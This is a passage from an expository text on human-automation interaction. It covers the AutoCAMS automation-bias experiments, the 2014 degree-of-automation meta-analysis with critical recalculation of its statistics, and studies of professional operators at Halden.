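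The operator who misunderstood the fault saw the meters disagree after a minute and a half and concluded that one of them was broken. This operator's information sampling and SACRI-type score both look fine. The misunderstanding shows up in the late diagnosis, the wrong choice of parameters and the debriefing.

The last operator knew the cause after two and a half minutes but waited for a field worker to inspect the pipe before closing it. This delay shows up only in the time between diagnosis and action and in the expert's scores for that part of the task. Whether it counts as poor planning or reasonable caution depends on the prepared solution, so experts need to decide this before the session.

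In practice, these intervals can occur out of order. Balaji and colleagues built a computer model of an operator that moves a valve slightly, watches the effect and then revises its plan. A person who works this way acts before reaching a diagnosis, so the first action in the log is a test of an idea. Asking operators to think aloud helps identify such tests, but it may also change how they work.

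A literature review for the NRC divides operators' thinking into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. The three operators failed at detecting, understanding and deciding. An operator who means to close pipe B but clicks on pipe A fails at acting, which appears in the log as a wrong command followed by a quick correction.

Teamwork can fail even when each person does well. If one crew member notices the open valve after a minute but does not mention it, the crew may respond as slowly as the operator who missed the fault. Leitner and Miller counted a crew as aware of the situation if at least one member understood it and could act on it, so this crew would count as aware. They also rated communication and asked operators what their colleagues were doing, which could reveal that the member had not shared the information.

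## A worked example: the AutoCAMS fault-diagnosis experiments

In 2012, Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology reported two experiments on AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The first had 56 engineering students who had never used the simulation. The researchers expected software that took over more of the fault-handling to help more while it worked and do more harm when it failed. The benefits were largely as expected, but the harm was less clear, partly because each group had only 14 people.

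### The task and the four groups

AutoCAMS keeps the cabin air within limits automatically until a malfunction occurs. The nine possible malfunctions are all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a leaking valve, a valve stuck open or a defective sensor. When one occurs, a master alarm lights up and a clock starts. The operator must work out the cause and choose the matching repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected gas by hand. If the order is correct, the alarm turns green. If it is wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator must keep controlling the gas by hand until the correct repair is finished.

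The students also had two side jobs. Once a minute they recorded the carbon dioxide level, and about twice a minute they had to click on an icon as soon as it appeared. These jobs took some of the attention the students could have given to checking, as other work does in a control room.

The four groups differed in what the software did after an alarm:

| Group | What the software does | What the student still has to do |
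|---|---|---|
| Manual | Raises the alarm | Find the fault, plan the response, order the repair and control the gas |
| Diagnosing aid | Also names the fault | Plan the response, order the repair and control the gas |
| Recommending aid | Also lists the actions to take | Carry out the listed actions |
| Acting aid | Also carries out the actions | Confirm the diagnosis and the plan |

On the first day, all the students spent four and a half hours learning to find and manage every fault by hand, and passed a written test. On the second day, the researchers assigned them to groups at random and let them practise. The aids were always right during practice. The researchers told the students that the aids were highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

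The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in block 1. In blocks 2 to 4, three groups used their aids, which diagnosed all 18 faults correctly. Block 4 ended with a seventh fault, which the aids misdiagnosed. The manual group had to solve the same fault without any diagnosis. In block 5, everyone worked by hand again.

### What the aids gained

In block 1, the groups chose the right repair at the first attempt for 81% to 87% of the faults. During the three blocks when the aids were in use, this rose to about 100% in the aided groups, while the manual group averaged 91%.

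Students were also faster with the acting aid. They issued the correct repair order after an average of 20.9 seconds, compared with 28.3 seconds with the diagnosing aid and 28.5 seconds with the recommending aid. All three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment, so better information cannot explain the difference. Students with the acting aid accepted the diagnosis sooner, partly because they checked it less than they should have. For the most complex faults, they usually opened the readings but left out the interventions that a full check also required.

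Over the three blocks, students with aids opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. This share did not fall, though they increasingly skipped readings that were useful but not necessary. They checked less completely when verification took more effort, opening 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium complexity and 91.1% for the hardest.

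Oxygen was outside its limits for an average of 103 seconds with the acting aid, against 143 with the diagnosing aid and 138 with the recommending aid. This was to be expected, since only the acting aid helped stabilize the system. Students with the acting aid also recorded carbon dioxide on time more often as soon as the aid came on, and their workload ratings dropped the most.

### Working by hand again

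Students in all three aided groups could still diagnose faults in block 5, and they did so faster than in block 1. The share of correct diagnoses did not change significantly. Two hours of receiving diagnoses had not stopped the students from improving with practice.

The results for gas control were different. Students who had used the diagnosing or recommending aid kept the oxygen within limits much better in block 5 than in block 1, while students who had used the acting aid did slightly worse. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators lose the fine parts of manual skill when they stop using them. But these students had learned the task only a day earlier, so they may have missed practice rather than lost a skill. During blocks 2 to 4, the other students stabilized the cabin by hand after 18 faults, while the acting aid did it for this group.

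The statistical evidence for this is thin. The difference was significant (p < 0.05) once the researchers combined the diagnosing and recommending groups and compared them with the acting group. Technical problems also left them without oxygen data for four students. Manzey and colleagues call the indications weak. The result also does not cover losing the aid halfway through a fault.

An experiment on an earlier version of AutoCAMS did stage that kind of loss, and people did better with the most automated aid than with the intermediate one. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared a computerized fault-finding guide, an aid that diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery, and an aid that also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. In 10% of the trials, the support failed completely. People were then slower to identify the fault with the advising aid than with the acting one,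 which the researchers had not expected. Records of which readings people opened suggest that the acting aid, while it was working, freed them from the recovery work and that they used the time to examine the fault.

Manzey and colleagues doubt that the degree of automation alone explains this. The acting aid in the 2002 experiment gave operators a fixed interval to object. They gained nothing by deciding quickly, so they had time to read the displays. In the 2012 experiment, the aid waited for the student to confirm, and confirming quickly sped up the work. Strong practice effects also make the 2002 experiment hard to interpret.

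If the objection is right, two aids with the same nominal degree of automation can have opposite effects on checking, depending on whether the software waits for consent or acts once a deadline passes. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because Lorenz's finding is about diagnosing faults. The 2012 students diagnosed faults no worse, but they were weaker at keeping the oxygen steady.

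### The wrong diagnosis

The aids were wrong for the first time on the seventh fault in block 4. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 ordered the wrong repair. In the manual group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not hard to identify.

| Group | Ordered the wrong repair | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 of 14 | 7% | 0.2% to 34% |
| Diagnosing aid | 6 of 14 | 43% | 18% to 71% |
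| Recommending aid | 7 of 14 | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| Acting aid | 5 of 14 | 36% | 13% to 65% |
| All three aids | 18 of 42 | 43% | 28% to 59% |

The interval for the acting aid shows how the calculation works. The lower limit is the true error rate p at which five or more of 14 students would make the error only 2.5% of the time. With C(14, k) for the number of ways to pick k students out of 14:

sum over k = 5 to 14 of C(14, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁴⁻ᵏ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.13

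The upper limit is the rate at which five or fewer would make the error only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.65.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that these errors occurred independently of the degree of automation. The counts are compatible with that conclusion, but also with large differences between the aids. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in error rates runs from 45 percentage points more errors with the recommending aid than with the acting aid to 20 points fewer. With five errors in one group of 14, another group of 14 would need 12 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test. If the true rates were 50% and 36%, an experimenter would need about 190 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment found no effect of the type of aid on this error, but it could have detected only a very large one.

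The effect of having any aid is clearer. The count is 18 of 42 for the three aids combined and 1 of 14 for manual work (p = 0.02 on the same test). When each aid is compared with manual work separately, only the recommending aid differs significantly (p = 0.03); p is 0.08 for the diagnosing aid and 0.16 for the acting aid.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how reliable the aid has to be before it is worth having. With a correct diagnosis, nearly every repair was right. With the wrong one, 57% of the aided students still got it right. The manual group was right 91% of the time in the same blocks. If the aid is right a fraction r of the time, aided students choose more correct repairs than unaided ones when:

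r + 0.57 × (1 − r) > 0.91, so r > 0.79

An aid that is right four times in five would therefore break even, and the one in the experiment was right 18 times out of 19. But this estimate counts every error equally, and a single wrong repair in a plant may do more harm than many small delays. It also assumes that people keep trusting an aid that is wrong one time in five, and the second experiment suggests that they don't.

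A wrong aid also seems to be worse than a missing one. In a study using a similar environmental-control simulation, the aid disappeared for one group and gave a wrong answer to another. The wrong answer reduced accuracy far more, while losing the aid mainly slowed people down.

### Looking but not seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to check it, and those readings plainly contradicted it.

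According to the log, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis and students who caught it spent about the same time on each reading until the failure. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who caught the error spent longer on each one, while those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues inferred that the students who followed the aid still opened the displays as they had learned to do but had stopped paying attention to what was on them. They called this "looking but not seeing" and compared it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view.

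The timing alone cannot prove this. A student who notices a contradiction will look longer, so the extra time could be a result of noticing it rather than the cause. The 11 might also have noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway.

In the second experiment, the researchers therefore asked the students directly. It had 88 engineering students, all with the acting aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped. The student then had to state what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to each other. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis:

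| What they had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Skipped at least one necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen | 4 |
| Opened every necessary reading, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

The student in the last row could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings.

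Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. They may have misread the gauge because they expected a normal value. The questions came after the decision, so they may instead have read the gauge correctly, forgotten the value, and inferred it from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Comparing them with the 77 does not settle which happened, because people who have just caught a contradiction have good reason to remember the numbers.

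The direct evidence for looking but not seeing thus comes from four people, though the behaviour of 11 others in the first experiment also fits it. Under either reading of the evidence, a rule that operators must open the relevant displays before accepting advice would not have stopped these students, because they did open them. Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are, which suggests that a rule to record the values would not be reliable either. A display that put the measured flow beside the flow the diagnosis predicts might work better, though neither experiment tried one.

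### One earlier failure

In the second experiment, also about experience, the researchers divided the 88 students into four groups of 22. They varied whether the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and whether it had also been wrong on the first fault of the session. All the students believed there would be five 30-minute blocks, so that nobody could guess when the end was near.

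| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The aid had not failed before | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| The aid had failed on the first fault | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once. The published chi-squared test gives p < 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

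A longer run of correct advice did not make the students more careless. Six of 44 students made the error after 5 correct diagnoses, and 5 of 44 made it after 20. Among students who had never seen a failure, the error was less common after the longer run. The students had been expected to check less as their trust grew, because skipping a check without bad consequences would encourage them to skip more.

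The students' ratings of trust did follow the expected course. Those who had seen no failure trusted the aid more with each of the first three blocks, but once it failed their trust fell below its starting level. An early failure caused a sharp drop that was still visible after five correct diagnoses, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen the early failure kept checking more thoroughly even as their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout, against 92.0% for the others, and took no longer to do so.

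This persistence is reasonable, because a student who has seen one wrong diagnosis in 21 has good grounds to expect another. After 20 correct diagnoses, a student has only the experimenter's word that the aid can be wrong. Experiencing one failure seems to have worked better than that warning, which everyone in both experiments had heard but which did not prevent 43% of the aided students in the first experiment from following the wrong diagnosis.

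With the acting aid and no earlier failure, 5 of 14 students made the error in the first experiment and 9 of 44 in the second. The gap could be due to chance or to differences in preparation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010), their first report of the second experiment, describes a 45-minute practical test on the day after training, which every student had to pass before taking part.

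### Practice with an aid that misses faults

If a single failure makes people more careful, trainers could stage failures. But an aid can fail in more than one way. An aid that raises alarms and diagnoses faults can miss a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or diagnose the wrong one, which can lead to a commission error.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested whether practice with one kind of failure protects against the other. Their 24 engineering students (one later excluded) used an AutoCAMS aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended actions, and all were told that it could fail. They then practised for an hour with ten faults. For half the students, the aid missed two of the faults. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenter had them record every fault and told them every 20 minutes how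 well they had done. For the other half, the aid caught and correctly diagnosed all ten.

The test lasted 100 minutes and had 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Students only told about failures | Students who had practised with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
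| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Practice with misses made students look at the system more during quiet periods and greatly reduced omission errors at the first miss. By the second miss, the students who had only heard about failures had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Each group had about ten students, so one person accounts for roughly ten percentage points of a group's error rate, but the gap at the first miss would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01).

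Commission errors, however, were spread almost evenly over the two groups, with 17 of the 23 students (74%) following the wrong diagnosis. By the fourteenth fault, every student had experienced two misses in the test itself, so both groups in this final comparison had experience of failure. The first nine faults allow a cleaner comparison, because only the practice group had experienced any misses by then. During those faults, the two groups checked the aid's diagnoses equally little, opening on average 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis.

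The likely explanation is that students learned only what the training failures showed them. A missed fault teaches students that something can be wrong even when the aid reports nothing, so they need to check the system during quiet periods. It does not teach them that a diagnosis might be wrong. Bahner and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the same aid in which the training failures were wrong diagnoses. Those students checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards but did not check the system more in quiet periods. Later experimenters tested people a week after training and also found very high rates of automation bias when those who had trained on an aid that missed faults received a wrong diagnosis.

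People evidently trust an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, even when one piece of software supplies both. This is sensible, because an aid can be good at detecting faults and poor at identifying them. It also means that training has to include each kind of failure operators might meet.

The 2008 students also differed from the 2012 students in why they went wrong. About 80% of the 2008 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some relevant reading, compared with only 7 of 18 in the first 2012 experiment. For the first nine faults, the 2008 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings, and those who caught it had opened 89%. How much people check predicts who will err when people check little, but it predicts much less when nearly everyone opens nearly everything, as in 2012. A larger share of the remaining errors then comes from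 people looking at the readings without paying attention.

### Tired operators

The Berlin laboratory tested the plausible guess that tired operators rely more on an aid. Of the 32 engineering students in the experiment, half used the diagnosing aid and half used the acting aid. Each student worked one session by day and another from four to eight in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, near the end of the second session, which was the day session for half the students and the night session for the other half.

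The students checked more when they were tired. At night they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer to order a repair. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, but only one of the 16 who received it at night did (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.04).

The extra care at night came with more reported effort and slower responses to the icon. Students with the acting aid diagnosed faults as fast at night as by day, but after losing it they had much more trouble working by hand than in the daytime session. Students who had used the diagnosing aid did not have this added trouble at night. The acting aid's harm to manual work was weak in the rested students of 2012 but easier to see in tired students.

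The students presumably knew that the researchers were interested in how tired they were, and they may have tried harder for one night than a shift worker does in the fourth week of a rota. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that people over-rely on automation simply to save effort, because these students put effort into checking when they had the least energy to spare.

### What students and a few hours of practice leave open

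Licensed operators can make these errors too, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in experts and in teams. But the student experiments can't tell us how often operators would make them. Even among similar students on the same simulation, with the aid failing for the first time or nearly so, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 74%. If training and small differences in procedure can change the figure that much, we can't assume that any one of these percentages would hold in a control room.

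Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students resemble the people who operate such systems. That seems fair for intelligence and technical interest, but an operator also knows the plant's history. An operator who remembers that a particular flow meter has been sticking since spring may have good reason to discount a contradictory reading. An operator may also have learned to distrust the aid's advice about one valve. In AutoCAMS, every fault had a fixed set of symptoms, all of which the students had learned the day before.

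Faults were also far too frequent to be realistic. Students faced six in 40 minutes, and an alarm alerted them each time there was something to diagnose. A plant operator may go months between uses of a diagnostic aid and may have forgotten how to check it. The stakes were also lower in the simulation, where a wrong repair order meant another minute or two of manual control, while in a plant it could mean shutting down a healthy pump.

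The most serious limit of these experiments is their short duration. The students used their aids for two hours and saw 18 correct diagnoses before the wrong one. Operators who had seen years of correct diagnoses might check the aid less. The second experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since 20 correct diagnoses did no more harm than 5, but both runs are very short compared with plant operation.

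The researchers also suspected that a few hours were too short to show how much manual skill people lose. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), who developed the simulation from which AutoCAMS descends, trained 25 people extensively on a complex control task and tested them for an hour. Eight months later, 17 of them returned without having practised. Their performance did not show the general decline that Sauer and his colleagues had predicted. With complex faults, they concentrated more on the main control task at the expense of other things. Manual skill may therefore last longer than Bainbridge feared, at least among people willing to return. But these people had spent the eight months away from the task, whereas an operator would spend them watching the automation do it and forming new habits of trust.

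## Pooling experiments: the 2014 meta-analysis of degree of automation

The main AutoCAMS experiment was so small that it could detect only large differences between the aids. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to look for patterns that single ones are too small to show. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation.

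The 2014 meta-analysis was designed to test the routine-failure trade-off, the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. This is also called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. According to the same claim, a higher degree of automation should reduce both the operator's workload and situation awareness, and the loss of situation awareness would explain why the operator copes badly with a failure.

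The shape of the trade-off matters to a designer as much as its existence. If failures did no extra harm until the automation reached a certain degree, a designer could automate up to that point without facing the trade-off.

### How they combined the experiments

The researchers searched for studies from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the studies reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings instead:

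1. They ranked each study's conditions by degree of automation. Working by hand got rank 0, the least automated aid rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on.
2. They sorted the study's measures into six groups: performance on the main task and on side tasks, each with working automation and after losing it, plus workload ratings and situation awareness.
3. For each group of measures, they ranked the conditions again by their results. Two conditions got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Otherwise they tied.
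4. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). They then averaged the taus across studies and tested whether the mean differed from zero in the predicted direction.

Only a complete loss of the automation counted towards return-to-manual performance. If an aid gave wrong advice and people followed it, the researchers counted this as a loss of situation awareness.

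| Outcome | Studies | Mean tau | Published p (one-sided) | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 | 0.23 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 | 0.10 |

The last column, which is not in the original paper, follows from the published test statistics. For return-to-manual performance, the nine taus have a standard deviation of 0.465, so:

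t = −0.337 ÷ (0.465 ÷ √9) = −2.18

With nine studies, a mean tau at least this far below zero would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and one at least this far from zero in either direction about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for the mean runs from −0.69 to 0.02.

A one-sided test is reasonable when an effect in the other direction is impossible or irrelevant, but here it was neither. Lorenz's spacecraft experiment had already found that people coped better after losing a more automated aid, and other researchers had argued that a medium level of automation was best. The two-sided figures are therefore safer, and only the benefit to routine performance is clearly significant in them.

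The workload figure also seems to contain an error. The published test statistic of −1.284 for 12 studies corresponds to a one-sided p of 0.11, twice the reported 0.056. These data only weakly support the usual claim that higher degrees of automation reduce workload, though the claim may well be true. Six studies found lower workload with more automation, four found no relation and two found higher workload.

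### One tau by hand

The table gives a tau of −0.816 for return-to-manual performance in the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment. Manzey and colleagues compared only the three aided groups on this measure. The diagnosing and recommending groups tied, and the acting group, which had the most automation, did worse.

Three conditions make three pairs. In two of them, diagnosing against acting and recommending against acting, the more automated aid gave the worse result. The remaining pair is a tie. The version of tau that allows for ties (tau-b) is:

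tau-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √[(all pairs − ties in automation) × (all pairs − ties in performance)]

tau-b = (0 − 2) ÷ √[(3 − 0) × (3 − 1)] = −2 ÷ √6 = −0.816

This matches the published value. The experimenters who tested the students called the indications weak, although a tau of −0.816 looks like a strong effect. Only one of their three measures, the time that oxygen spent outside its limits, showed a difference between the aids. When a study had several measures, the meta-analysts merged their rankings into one. Merging two complete ties with one real ranking leaves the order of that ranking unchanged, so the two measures that showed no difference did not bring the tau closer to zero.

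The test behind the remaining measure was F(1, 38) = 4.46, which converts to an ordinary correlation of:

r = √[4.46 ÷ (4.46 + 38)] = 0.32

So a moderate effect on one measure out of three entered the meta-analysis as a rank correlation of −0.816.

The same study's tau for situation awareness is −0.707. Four conditions give this value when the manual group does best and the three aids tie, since −3 ÷ √(6 × 3) = −0.707. This fits the errors students made when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which did not differ significantly between the three aids. The tau therefore shows that situation awareness was worse with an aid than without one, but not whether a more automated aid makes it worse still.

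Errors like these are also an odd measure of situation awareness, because researchers who infer poor awareness from people following wrong advice cannot then use poor awareness to explain why people followed it.

### What the ranks hide

Because the ranks depend on significance, they reflect the size of the experiment as well as the size of the effect. Suppose two experiments each compare a less automated aid with a more automated one, and takeover times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds.

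| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 100 | 10 |
| Extra takeover time with more automation | 6 seconds | 15 seconds |
| p | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Tau | −1 | 0 |

The experiment with the larger delay counts as having found no effect. The one with the smaller delay gets the most extreme possible tau, because with two conditions tau can only be −1, 0 or 1. The average also gives each study the same weight, whatever its size.

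The meta-analysts acknowledged that this coding was coarse and thought it might have led them to underestimate trends, as can happen in experiment B. But it can also exaggerate trends, as experiment A and the AutoCAMS example show. The mean tau of −0.337 therefore gives some indication of how consistently studies found harm, but a designer cannot use it to estimate how many seconds slower an operator will be.

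### The claimed boundary

In the meta-analysis, participants' expertise, the number of tasks and the type of display made no visible difference to the strength of the trade-off. The one feature that did was whether a study compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects or carries out actions. In the six studies that made this comparison, the mean tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, far stronger than in the full set.

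They concluded that the risk rises most when automation begins to choose actions. Their explanation was that people remember and understand a situation better when they have to generate a response themselves. An operator who is told which pipe to close doesn't have to think about the state of the tank. They advised designers who are worried about takeovers to leave operators some part in both choosing and carrying out actions.

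The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the boundary is much weaker than six studies would provide, because only two of them have a tau for return-to-manual performance. Their values, −0.816 and −1, average −0.91. The two studies are the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, in which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested tired students using the same simulation in the same laboratory.

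Neither experiment puts the boundary where the meta-analysis does. The recommending aid in the 2012 experiment selected the actions, yet its group performed about as well as the group with the diagnosing aid. The sleep-loss experiment compared a diagnosing aid with an acting one, so it cannot show where between them the harm begins. On this evidence, the loss starts when the automation carries out the actions, one stage later than in the meta-analysis.

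A simpler explanation, that steady manual control needs more practice than diagnosis, also fits. If it is right, software that operates the tank's valves would be a greater concern than software that recommends which valve to close.

### Whose experiments they were

The 18 experiments covered drones, robotic arms, air traffic control, aircraft icing, military command and spacecraft life support. This variety helps show whether the trade-off is general, because a pattern found across such different tasks is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one. But the studies counted quite different things as performance, such as steering accurately in one and choosing the right option in another, and none involved a power station or refinery.

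The nine studies of takeovers were less varied. Mica Endsley co-authored four, Lorenz led two and Manzey's laboratory produced two. The ninth, on air traffic control, found no relation.

Four of the 18 experiments, including the two in the boundary comparison, had a meta-analyst among their authors. This is not improper in a small field, and leaving out relevant studies would have been worse. But one meta-analyst assigned the ranks and two others checked them, so nobody independent judged how to merge several measures into one ranking. The two Berlin studies also had two of the three most negative taus for return-to-manual performance. The mean of the other seven is −0.17 (one-sided p = 0.14).

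Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, picked out the four studies that used other people:

| Participants | Tau for routine performance | Tau for return-to-manual performance |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their own expertise | −0.816 | Not measured |
| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic drone task | 0 | Not measured |
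| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full-scope simulator | 1 | Not measured |

Only one of the four supports even the benefit to routine performance. The meta-analysis reported that expertise did not alter the trade-off, but it included only one takeover result from professionals, so it had almost no chance of detecting a difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the meta-analysis might help predict how people behave in simple work settings, but objected that it included no warning about complex ones. In a later reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues conceded that the lack of real operators was an obvious drawback. By then Jamieson and Skraaning had run their own test with licensed nuclear operators, and the two groups dispute how to interpret it.

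### Turning the trade-off into predictions

A designer choosing between two systems needs a forecast for each. In 2017 Angelia Sebok and Christopher Wickens described three software tools for this purpose, all developed with NASA funding.

The tools share a model of how people notice a change on a display. People take longer to notice a change when it is faint, far from where they are looking or unexpected, or when they are busy. In the model, complacency arises because automation makes failures rarer and so less expected.

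The first tool, for designers of flight management systems (the computers that help pilots plan and fly a route), flags features that pilots are likely to miss, such as mode changes. To check it, Sebok and Wickens had five raters use it to score three systems. The scores ranked the systems in the order experts had predicted, which would happen by chance one time in six.

Another tool predicts how astronauts will handle a robotic arm. It compares steering by hand, steering along a displayed path and letting the automation steer. With more automation, the arm moves more smoothly, so the operator has less to look at and expects fewer errors. The tool therefore predicts fewer glances at the display that would reveal a wrong movement. In an experiment with 36 highly trained people, more automation improved routine control and lowered workload but made people worse at detecting and managing failures.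 The tool's predictions for the three conditions correlated 0.97 with the results.

The third tool predicts how someone who has to steer the arm while watching AutoCAMS will respond to a failure. It adjusts the prediction for the degree and reliability of the automation, how noticeable the failure is, and whether an aid gives wrong advice or none. In the test, an aid that had been diagnosing faults and guiding repairs unexpectedly gave no help at the end of the session. Across four conditions, the predictions correlated 0.99 with fault detection time and 0.88 with repair time.

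These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. With three conditions, a correlation of 0.97 has a p-value of 0.16, and with four conditions, a correlation of 0.88 has a p-value of 0.12. Correlation also ignores absolute error, so a model that predicted exactly double every repair time would have a correlation of 1. The robotic-arm results are not independent support for the meta-analysis, which had already included that experiment before it was published.

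Designers need absolute sizes to weigh a benefit against a cost. Suppose software that closes a leaking pipe by itself saves 30 seconds on every ordinary leak, but leaves the operator 10 minutes slower when it fails. If it fails on a fraction p of leaks, it saves time overall when:

30 × (1 − p) > 600 × p, so p < 0.048

It would have to work in at least 20 of every 21 leaks. Different figures would change that threshold considerably, and if a slow response can destroy the heating coil, time is the wrong measure. The meta-analysis gives the likely direction of each effect but neither of the two numbers used in the calculation.

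Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more refined models would solve this. They argued that complex plants behave too unpredictably, and that the necessary data on human performance will probably never exist. They also questioned whether designers can rank real systems at all. They cited a report for the US aviation regulator, which described how several airlines had adopted a fixed hierarchy of automation levels and then abandoned it because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many ways. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

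Those examples show that a single scale of automation describes a whole cockpit or plant poorly. They matter less when a designer is choosing between two versions of one aid, where one does everything the other does and more. The meta-analysis included only comparisons of this kind.

### Later reviews

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 address related questions and do not replace the 2014 estimates. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change, and found lower workload and moderately better task performance. Adaptive automation may therefore be a way around the trade-off, but comparing it with other arrangements does not show what happens as a fixed system takes on more of the work. Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis (2025), *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior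 and Engagement*, covers drivers' workload, where they look and what else they do while the car's automation is on. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, grouped the findings of 52 papers on human-automation interaction into themes but did not calculate any average effect.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), the most relevant addition on the proposed explanation, combined 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This supports the link from awareness to performance, though not specifically to performance after a failure. It leaves open whether more automation reduces awareness, for which the 2014 evidence was borderline.

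Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, considers it an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds for the general public using generative AI, because researchers established it only with trained operators on well-defined tasks. However, most of the people in the 2014 meta-analysis were trained only in a loose sense, since they were students who had learned the task for the experiment.

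## Experiments with professionals in realistic control rooms

The 2014 meta-analysis contained only one takeover result from professionals, and they were air traffic controllers. Halden's researchers had run about a dozen projects on automation since 1997, and their data could help fill this gap. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four of these studies, which other researchers had led. Two explored the idea of grading automation or looked for its effects, and two compared several degrees of automation directly. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that predictions based on the degree of automation have a weak basis in complex work settings.

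### Grading whole scenarios

The 1998 experiment ran on NORS, Halden's simulator of a pressurized water reactor. The experimenters believed that the degree of automation in a real plant can't be separated from the work, because more automation gives operators different things to do. They therefore had experts class realistic scenarios as high or low in automation and high or low in complexity, rather than varying the automation within one scenario.

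This approach made the work realistic but the comparison less clean. If crews do worse in a highly automated scenario, the scenario itself may be harder. Jamieson and Skraaning called the approach a double-edged sword, and their reanalysis gave ambiguous results.

They then checked the grading itself. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had graded six scenarios, and the simulator had recorded how many automatic devices took part in each, how long they were active and how often operators took over from them. If the grades described something real, a formula based on these records should reproduce them. Two invented scenarios on the tank show the difficulty:

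| | Slow leak | Burst of equipment trips |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic devices that act | 1 controller, for 60 minutes | 12 protections and programs, for 1 minute each |
| Manual actions | 10, of 1 minute each | 4, of 1 minute each |
| Devices minus manual actions | 1 − 10 = −9 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Automatic minutes minus manual minutes | 60 − 10 = 50 | 12 − 4 = 8 |

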